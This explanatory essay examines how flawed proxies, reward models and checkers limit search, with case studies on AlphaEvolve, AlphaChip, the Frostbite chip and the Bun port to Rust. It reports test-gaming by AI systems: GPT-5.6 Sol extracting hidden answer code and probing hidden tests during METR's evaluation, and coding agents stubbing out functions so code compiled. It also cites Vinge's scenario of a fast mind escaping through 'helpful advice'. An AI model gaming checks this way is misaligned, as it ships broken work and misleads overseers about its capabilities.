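Compute can sometimes improve the proxy too. Suppose a coarse simulation of a wing has a correlation of 0.5 with performance in flight, and a finer one has a correlation of 0.75. An engineer with enough compute for a million coarse simulations should switch to the finer kind if each takes less than a thousand times as much compute. Random noise in the scores, which misled the searches for scaffolds, also lowers the correlation. Repeated measurement reduces this noise, but it does not help when cells in a dish respond differently from patients, because every repeat has the same error.

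### When more search makes the result worse

Under the normal model, a proxy that is weakly but positively correlated with the true goal slows improvement but never reverses it. More search can make the true result worse when the highest proxy scores come mostly from errors in the proxy.

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring. It scores higher than any candidate that doesn't, but its true value is only average. Among the rest, the correlation between proxy score and true value is 0.75.

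| Candidates searched | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.41 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.61 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.00 |

Extra search improves the design up to about 10,000 candidates. Beyond that, it makes the design worse, even if the computing is free, while the proxy score keeps rising. An ordinary test of the proxy would hardly reveal the problem, because if the flaw inflates a score by ten standard deviations, it adds only 10²/100,000, or 0.001, to the proxy's mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy.

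Research on this effect in language models often uses reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, say that Gao and colleagues (2022) analysed how optimising against a reward model can degrade true performance. Later theoretical work examines best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), the average reward may fail to grow with N even if the reward model's mean squared error is limited. This can happen when the language model's own answers do not cover good answers well enough. A variant that accepts or rejects answers, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, reduces the problem.

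*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a limit for answers that are either right or wrong. As N grows, the chance that the chosen answer is right approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, which is zero in the example with the flaw. The limit does not depend on how well the scorer separates ordinary answers.

How often the top-scoring answer is correct can vary greatly between subjects. Iyengar examined a score that combines the verdicts of many weak checkers. On a set of mathematics problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for answers selected by language models acting as judges. On a set of science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43 per cent of the time, while a single call to a judge gave 46 to 49 per cent.

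### Checkers that pass wrong answers

A checker that only passes or fails candidates can also limit what search achieves. One programming task that Stroebl and colleagues examined asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down, so that 2.5 became 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. This is a false positive, and a search that stops at the first pass will keep it.

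Iyengar gives a formula for this situation. Let p be the chance that one answer is right, τ the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that an answer is both right and accepted is a = τp, and the chance that an answer is accepted at all is s = a + f(1 − p). If the system generates N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random, the chance that it submits a right answer is

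(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor containing N is the chance that at least one answer passes, which extra compute can bring close to 1. The factor a/s is the share of accepted answers that are right. It does not depend on N, so the product cannot exceed a/s, however many attempts are made.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones.

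| Attempts | Right answer submitted, perfect checker | Right answer submitted, flawed checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 17% |

A checker that occasionally accepts wrong answers causes little loss in a short search. Iyengar proves that the average loss from false positives is at most the number of attempts times the average false-positive rate. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, the average loss over ten attempts is at most one percentage point. The same checker could be inadequate for a search with ten thousand attempts. A proof checker such as Lean does not limit the number of useful attempts in this way.

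Stroebl and colleagues measured how accurate language models can become at writing short programs by retrying until a checker accepts one. As the checker, they used the tests from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP. They then used much larger sets of tests to determine which accepted programs were correct. For most models, they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For some models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so these models cannot match GPT-4o however many times they retry.

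Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured ceilings do not apply to current systems. However, there is still a ceiling whenever the checker accepts some wrong answers.

Some of the failures result from gaps in the specification. One task is to return a sorted list of words, but the instructions leave unclear what the program should do with an empty list. Programs that reported an error in that case failed because the tests required them to return an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues expect this kind of ambiguity to affect weak and strong models similarly, but they did not test this.

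They also considered the harm a wrong program can do, such as introducing a bug into released software. They fitted a simple model to results from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In the fitted model, 58 per cent of tasks are easy, and Llama solves them 87 per cent of the time. The other 42 per cent are hard, and Llama solves them 13 per cent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and reject three-quarters of wrong ones. If Llama keeps trying until a program passes, these figures imply the following chances.

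| Attempt | Search ends here with a right program | Search ends here with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

By the third attempt, nearly all the easy tasks are finished, and the search is more likely to end with a wrong program than a right one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, the user should not make any attempts.

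In their experiments, Stroebl and colleagues tried several values for the harm done by a wrong program. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. When wrong programs did little harm, the best number was much higher for some models, and the researchers could not explain why.

Iyengar later reported replicating the link between model strength and false positives, but with a different measure. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them. For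 example, if the strong model is right 90 per cent of the time and the weak one 10 per cent, about 3 per cent of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 12 per cent of the weak model's.

### Spending compute on checking

Since false positives limit what more attempts can achieve, a designer may do better to use the compute for checking. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes artificial checkers that reject about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of wrong programs. If they accept every correct program and a model solves a problem one time in five, Iyengar's formula gives ceilings of 25, 33 and 50 per cent, so even the strictest checker leaves half the submitted programs wrong.

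An outside tool can make a checker more accurate. *T1* (2025), on small language models that use tools for checking, includes a proof that, in a simple case where half the candidate answers are right, rejecting more of the wrong ones always improves the choice among two or more candidates. If a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers, and a tool raises the share of wrong answers it rejects from 80 to 95 per cent, the ceiling on the accuracy of the choice rises from 82 to 95 per cent.

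Asking the same kind of checker repeatedly is less dependable. If nine judges each accept a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority will accept it only about 10 per cent of the time. But if the same wrong answers fool every judge, the majority will still accept wrong answers 30 per cent of the time. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models acting as judges. On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the models, and going from one call to nine changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On the science questions, the extra calls raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

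Voting among candidate answers can have the same weakness. Given enough attempts, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer for 98 per cent of another set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43 per cent. The 55-point gap comes from failing to select a right answer, and generating more answers would not close it.

Stricter checking can also do harm by rejecting good work. When a programming agent had one attempt at each software problem, it solved 32.5 per cent of them. Filtering its solutions through a language model reduced this to 25.1 per cent, because the filter discarded correct solutions and the agent had no others to submit. Strict filtering became worthwhile once the agent had about four attempts.

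Iyengar recommends running a small trial on problems with known answers before deciding how to divide a budget between models, attempts and checks. On new problems, a plan based on such a trial came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost 2.5 points or more in at least one setting. But the trial requires known answers, which may take years to obtain for a new drug or policy.

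### Three scores for one model

Flawed scoring also affects measurements of AI systems' capabilities. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR summarises the results as a 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

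GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts.

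| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure ignores that the model may also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as the same as working it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

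METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. It also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may be how people specified the tasks.

The choice of rule would matter just as much when comparing computing budgets. Suppose a model trained with a tenth of the compute had a 5-hour time horizon and never cheated. The larger model's horizon would be about twice as long under METR's usual rule, and more than fifty times as long if cheating counted as success.

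## Reports from systems that design chips, algorithms and software

Companies now use automated search on data centres, chips and software that millions of people depend on. The problems in their reports are more valuable than those in the fixed-budget experiments, but the companies usually choose the cases, run the tests and publish the results themselves.

### What AlphaEvolve needs from its users

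AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system behind several of the mathematical records above, requires the user to supply a complete starting program, with markers around the parts it may change (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The program can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number, but it has to run. The user must also write an evaluation function, which takes a candidate and returns one or more scores.

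For a problem about graphs (networks of points and lines), the evaluation function might run the candidate program, check that the graph it outputs has the required property, and return the graph's size. Other evaluations take far more computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate, because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from its language models. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions and could handle only evaluations that took less than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve does not cover tasks that require experiments by hand.

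*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns calculations on encrypted data, lists the same requirements: expert instructions, an initial code example and an evaluator.

The preparation can take hours or months. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, needed at most a few hours on average to set up each of 67 mathematical problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions. The mathematical problems mostly came with an exact objective, whereas the experts in the second study often learned what to specify only by looking at early results, much like Simon's architect.

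### Google's data centres and chips

Google uses a program called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processing capacity is free. Google's engineers described this as a packing problem with two quantities, processing capacity and memory. They had AlphaEvolve search for a formula to rank the machines that Borg had already found able to run a job. A bad formula could therefore waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that couldn't run it.

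The search began with the formula Google was already using. A simulator scored each candidate on past records from Google's data centres. The winner was

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m is the same share for memory. A machine on which the job would take half of each scores −3. One on which it would take nine-tenths of the processing capacity and a tenth of the memory scores −10.1, because this would leave a lot of memory that few other jobs could use.

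Google tested the formula on recent workloads not used in the search, then introduced it across its whole fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that it continuously recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. This is the best-supported of AlphaEvolve's practical results, because Google measured it in normal operation as well as in a simulator. But Novikov and colleagues do not say how much compute the search used, and a much smaller search might have found a formula this short.

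They also describe three attempts to speed up or simplify the hardware and software that run Google's AI models. Tensor processing units (TPUs) are Google's own AI chips.

| Task | Starting point | Check | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting large matrix multiplications into blocks on TPUs | Rules written by engineers | Running time on real chips, with half of the input sizes held out | 23% faster on average |
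| A central routine of a Transformer, on graphics processors | Code that a compiler had already optimised | Matching outputs on random inputs, then confirmation by experts | 32% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit for TPUs | A highly optimised circuit | Verification tests and chip designers | Removal of unnecessary bits |

AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication routine reduced the total training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1 per cent. A routine that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so these multiplications probably account for around 5 per cent of training. Even a search with unlimited compute could not have saved more than that by speeding them up. AlphaEvolve took days on a task that used to take engineers several months, and the engineering time saved may have been worth more to Google than the speed-up.

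Novikov and colleagues mention that tools used later in the design process found the same circuit improvement independently, which weakens the result because the finished chip would probably have had the improvement anyway. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean praises a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. The article does not give the saving in power or area, or make clear whether this is the same circuit.

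### Multiplying matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice to four-by-four matrices takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

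Programmers can apply the new method repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues explain that this is not possible with earlier methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six repetitions take about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The benefit for real numbers is doubtful, because the new method multiplies complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers, and each complex multiplication takes at least three real multiplications.

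The researchers supplied much of the mathematics. Since Strassen's work, mathematicians have known that they can describe matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional table and break it into simple pieces, one for each multiplication, so a search can look for a breakdown with fewer pieces. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program for this search, and AlphaEvolve rewrote it in 15 steps, changing how the program started, added randomness and penalised awkward numbers. The evaluation function ran each version from several random starts and rounded the results to whole and half numbers so that it could check them exactly.

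AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 different sizes. For two three-by-three matrices, it only matched the best known method, which uses 23 multiplications. For some sizes, the results improved when the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program, so prior knowledge added something that the search had not found on its own.

### Power grids

Electricity grid operators have to decide how much power each station produces and at what voltage, to meet demand cheaply without overloading any line. Engineers call this the optimal power flow problem. A trained neural network can generate settings very quickly, but if they violate a physical constraint, slower software has to correct them.

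Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve helped one such network increase its share of proposals that were feasible without repair from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. This large improvement is over the team's own earlier network, not over the methods that grid operators use. The article also gives no costs, and feasible settings may be expensive. Google says in a shorter announcement that AlphaEvolve has demonstrated in simulations the potential to stabilise power grids.

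The article includes many other successes. Google's Spanner database writes more data than users ask it to, and AlphaEvolve cut the ratio between the two by 20 per cent. The transport company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routes by 10.4 per cent over a heavily optimised earlier solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If both figures refer to the same routes, those routes had totalled about 144,000 kilometres a year, which is modest for a transport company. Google DeepMind gives no compute figures for any of these projects and does not say how many others failed. Google also sells the system. Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, announced in July 2026 that it had become generally available to cloud customers.

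### How the formulation changed 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, give a more balanced account because they also list the problems on which AlphaEvolve failed to match the best known result. It rediscovered that result in most cases and improved on it in several. They tried more than one formulation and found that the choice greatly affected the results.

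One example problem is to find a graph on 50 points with as many lines as possible, but with no triangles and no loops of four lines. There are 1,225 possible lines, so there are 2^1225 graphs. An ordinary search would add and remove lines one at a time until no small change helped. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead search through programs that produce graphs. The best graph has 175 lines and is highly regular, so a short program can describe it. Most of the mediocre graphs in which an ordinary search gets stuck have no short description. Searching through programs therefore favours regular graphs.

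However, calling a language model takes vastly more computation than changing one line of a graph. Georgiev and colleagues addressed this with what they call search mode, in which each candidate is a program that looks for good graphs. The evaluation function runs the program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores the best graph it finds. A single call to the language model can then start a search through millions of graphs. Each new program also starts from the best graph so far, so one program can make rough early progress and another can refine the result.

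In the other formulation, generalizer mode, the program has to solve the problem for every size. This is harder, but the answer is more useful to a mathematician. For a problem about finite geometry, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, another Google system called Deep Think proved that it worked, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean code. A search for the best answer at one size could have used any amount of compute without producing such a result, because it was not set up to find a general rule.

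Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements to a candidate raised its score a little, and that it sometimes struggled when they did not. They also found that the choice of checker strongly affected the results. Both findings agree with the theory of search, in which a procedure gains little from scores that don't indicate where to look next.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

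The longest public argument about what compute contributes to a design system is about chip layout. A block, which is one part of a chip, can contain hundreds of macros (large components, mostly memories) and millions of small logic cells. The positions of the macros affect the length of the wires, and so the chip's speed and power consumption. Human experts can spend weeks choosing these positions.

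In a 2021 *Nature* article, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that places macros one at a time on a grid. An older method then positions the small cells in groups. Because calculating the real speed and power takes too long, the system scores the layout by a proxy cost that combines estimates of wire length, wire crowding and component density. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system's neural network to lower it. The researchers claimed that in under six hours the system produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on all the main measures.

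Google's researchers first trained the network on 20 blocks from the company's own chips, using 20 graphics processors for 48 hours, or 960 processor-hours. For each new block, they continued training on 16 processors for up to six hours, or 96 processor-hours at most. The initial training therefore took at least as much processor time as ten new blocks, and it becomes a small part of the total only if Google designs many more than ten.

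Cheng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the results. Google had published much of its code but not its chip designs, so the team rebuilt the missing code and used public designs. They compared the system with simulated annealing, a decades-old search procedure that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout, but less often as it goes on. Annealing usually reached a lower proxy cost than Google's system, and human experts and a commercial program usually produced better finished layouts. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, reviewed the published evidence and concluded that Google's method performed worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in November 2024 in "That Chip Has Sailed". Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since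 Synopsys sells chip-design tools and Google was defending its own work.

In its reply, Google objects that Cheng and colleagues used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped training before the results had levelled off. If so, their results may understate what the system can do. But at these budgets, simulated annealing did better without a neural network. To show that learning is the better use of compute, Google would have to give annealing an equally large budget.

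Cheng and colleagues trained the network from scratch on each design, without pre-training it on other blocks. Google considers this a basic error because the system is supposed to improve with experience of other blocks. In the *Nature* article, a network trained from scratch for 24 hours did worse than a pre-trained one after 12. However, Google wrote in the notes published with its code that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the article, which was a reasonable basis for leaving out pre-training. Google did not release a pre-trained network until 2024.

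Google's chip-layout code sorted small cells into groups using positions that a commercial program had already calculated. When Cheng and colleagues replaced these with uninformative positions, the wires in the finished layouts became roughly 7 to 10 per cent longer. This suggests that some of the learning system's apparent success came from the commercial program's search. Google replied that the positions served only to balance the groups, and that it had seen no loss of quality when it left them out and made the grouping program produce more balanced groups.

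Cheng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the proxy cost and the measures that matter in a finished chip. Google objected that they had calculated the correlation only for layouts whose proxy cost was already low. Both points can be right. A proxy that separates terrible layouts from decent ones may still be a poor guide among the decent ones, and extra search mostly takes place there.

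Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs, and that on 25 blocks of the Trillium generation the wires were on average 6.2 per cent shorter than in its engineers' layouts. This is good evidence that the layouts are usable, but it does not show whether annealing with the same amount of compute would have done as well, and outsiders cannot test that without the designs. The two sides' experiments differ in compute, pre-training, chip designs and manufacturing process, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed to any one of these.

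### Frostbite

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, says that its AI agents have designed and verified a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. Nearly all the details in Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* come from the company. Architect Labs has reasons to present the project favourably, because it designs chips for other firms and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), plans to spend some of its recent funding on more computing infrastructure.

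While a program runs, many processors work out which of its instructions depend on each other. Frostbite's programs are interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990 in which a program is a graph and each step rewrites a connected pair of nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can process them in any order or all at once. A program that places five queens on a five-by-five board so that none attacks another needs 3,183 small operations. The longest chain that has to run in order is 262 steps, so on average about 12 operations can run at once.

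Before the agents started, people chose the workloads the processor had to run well. Architect Labs says the agents began with no assumptions about the processor's structure, but they read research papers before settling on a concept. Their first plan was a 141-page document in English. The company deleted it after the agents produced a first circuit description, because many of the plan's estimates were far from what was physically possible.

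The agents then wrote the specification in ASL, the company's own formal language, which translates into Lean. A computer can check a formal specification, and the company says this prevents a large class of bugs and makes it harder for agents to game their objectives. Such a check cannot guarantee that the workloads are the right ones.

Simulating the circuit was slow, so the agents built a software model of the chip that ran about 200 times faster. At first its power estimates were wrong by up to almost 250 per cent, but an automatic procedure adjusted the model until it agreed with the circuit design to within 5 per cent. Each idea had to pass a check against the specification and a trial in the fast model before the agents built it into the circuit and measured its power use. The agents tried 58 ideas and kept 37. That is far fewer than the thousands of candidates in an AlphaEvolve run,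 so most of the compute probably went into working out and testing each idea. The company has not said how much compute it used.

Architect Labs compared a cluster of four Frostbite units with a conventional processor of similar size. It tuned the design on 10 workloads and held out the other 15 until the final evaluation.

| Workloads | Performance per watt relative to the conventional processor |
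|---|---|
| 10 used for tuning | 6.02 times |
| 15 held out | 3.83 times |
| All 25 | 4.59 times |

The held-out figure is the better guide to performance on new programs. The advantage there is 36 per cent smaller, which may mean that the agents fitted the design too closely to the ten workloads they could see, or that those ten happened to suit this kind of chip. The company could check by measuring an early version of Frostbite on both groups. If that version's advantage was already about 1.6 times as large on the ten as on the held-out workloads, tuning did not cause the gap.

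Results on the held-out workloads range from 1.15 times for a simple recursive calculation to 23.12 times for an operation common in image processing. The average of all fifteen is 3.83 times, which falls to about 3.4 without the best result.

The Frostbite figures come from simulations of a design for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, as no physical chip exists. Architect Labs says legal reasons prevent it from naming the processor it used for comparison. That processor executes instructions strictly in order, unlike the faster ones in laptops and servers, which the company plans to test against later. The design's clock speed also fell from 800 megahertz in an early estimate to 500 in the final layout, and a physical chip could perform differently from the simulations.

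### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and their mistakes had caused many crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects much of the code that would cause such errors. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used Anthropic's language model Claude to translate the whole program from Zig to Rust in 11 days.

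*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually full account. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released. The specification consisted of the old program, which was 535,496 lines long, and a test suite that makes over a million checks on each of the main platforms. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. Very few software projects start with such a complete description of what the result should do.

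Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 agents then worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. Once all the files were translated, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents fixed those and then worked through the failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

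The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

People still had to correct the process. Early on, agents working in the same folder undid each other's changes. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones, so the code compiled but those functions did nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the practice stopped within hours. Running more agents with the old instructions would have produced more empty functions.

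More agents would also have shortened only part of the work. The agents began committing code on 4 May and were fixing compiler errors by the early hours of 6 May. Testing on the six platforms started on 8 May and took most of the last six days. The tests ran on other machines, some took more than a minute each, and many repairs depended on their results.

The new version passed every test, but its users and developers have since found 19 faults that the old one did not have. One came from a type of check that looks the same in both languages. In Zig, the code inside the check always runs, but the Rust equivalent leaves it out of the version that goes to users. Another came from a placeholder value that an agent had left in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. No test had used that many. Since the port, the team has used more compute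 on checking, and an automatic tester has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, leading to around 15 proposed fixes.

Sumner reports that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs and is 2 to 5 per cent faster. In a test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, its memory use reached 609 megabytes, down from 6,745. The port is strong evidence that compute can now replace a great deal of skilled labour when the specification is nearly complete. It does not show search discovering a better design, because much of the improvement comes from the features of Rust, which a person had chosen in advance.

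Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun. This confirms that the new version of Bun is in everyday use, but it doesn't confirm the cost or the estimate of a year's work.

### The missing comparison

Only the Bun report gives the total cost of compute, and none of these projects has a published second run that differs only in the amount of compute. The closest available comparisons come from AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

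Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one of their problems with 2 to 20 parallel processes, repeating each setting 10 to 100 times. With 20 processes, it beat the best published result much sooner than with 2, but made more calls to the language model in total. Ten times as many processes therefore cut the waiting time by less than a factor of ten. The experiment measured how fast the system reached a fixed target, not how much better the final answer became.

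They also compared an expensive language model with one that cost 15 times less for each token it read and 30 times less for each token it wrote. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same score. If the calls were of similar length, it did so for between a seventh and a fifteenth of the price, a few dollars in total. But on a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that mixed the two did better than runs with only the best models, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

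Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on two problems with parts removed one at a time, and each removal made the results worse. They plot the scores against the share of the computing budget used but never give the size of the budget, which also makes outside comparisons hard to interpret. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Its developers gave it the same budget as two other open systems but could not match AlphaEvolve's.

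Selection is a further problem. Novikov and colleagues report that, across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent where it fell short. There is no similar count of attempts and successes for the commercial projects. Reports of gains from 15 customers would give a new customer reason for optimism if 20 had tried the system, but would mean very little if 500 had.

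Google could supply some of the missing evidence fairly easily, because it already has the simulator, the old formula and the held-out workloads from the data-centre project. It could repeat that search several times with a tenth of the original compute, and several times with ten times as much, to show how much of the 0.7 per cent gain depended on compute.

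## Arguments about intelligence as a general advantage

Nobody can yet test how well a machine would design things if it thought far faster or far better than people. Forecasts about such machines therefore rely on arguments about what intelligence is, what it has done for humans and what limits it.

### A dog's mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He used the example to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-quality mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind.

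Vinge did think that speed could be useful. If a prisoner thought a million times faster than the guards, each minute for the guards would give the prisoner almost two years to plan an escape. Vinge expected such a prisoner to get out by offering "helpful advice". Unlike the dog, however, the prisoner already has a human mind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many well-organised smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

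Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed. It would have more thoughts, but from the same range of possible thoughts as before, so if no dog can think of algebra, a fast dog can't either. Similarly, a circle-packing program confined to symmetric layouts can't find the record packing, however fast it runs, because that packing is asymmetric.

The example leaves open the possibility that extra compute could improve the quality of a mind. Vinge added that a dog's mind might achieve more if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up. In machine learning, training is the equivalent of this rewiring, and it takes compute. The thought experiment therefore applies only to the narrow version of the tenfold question, in which a trained model stays fixed.

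More compute can sometimes make up for a poorer design. The older LSTM networks could match a Transformer's accuracy with enough extra compute, though the amount they needed kept growing.

The closest real case to the fast dog may be OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. The AI researcher François Chollet writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that it beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Its long experience gave it great skill but little flexibility. Language models have since become much more versatile by training on text about almost every subject, so the kind of experience matters as well as the amount.

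Adding minds also has limits. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online with help from four chess masters. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses this example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) and attributes the crowd's defeat to the slowness of human speech. One game is weak evidence, and programs may be able to share information far more fully than people do. But programs also waste effort when they run in parallel, as AlphaEvolve's processes did.

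### Chollet and Yudkowsky on specialised minds

Yudkowsky was replying to "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", a 2017 essay in which Chollet argued that no mind is generally intelligent. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He doubted that a human brain would survive for more than a few days in an octopus's body, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands and eyes. He also argued that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. He therefore compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

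Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power and have not solved most of the world's major problems. He reasoned that they would do much better if intelligence were such a great advantage.

Yudkowsky answered that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot, although evolution prepared neither for it. He thought the comparison between people was uninformative because all human brains are about the same size and have the same basic design. By the same reasoning, someone could observe that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets and conclude that humans can't either.

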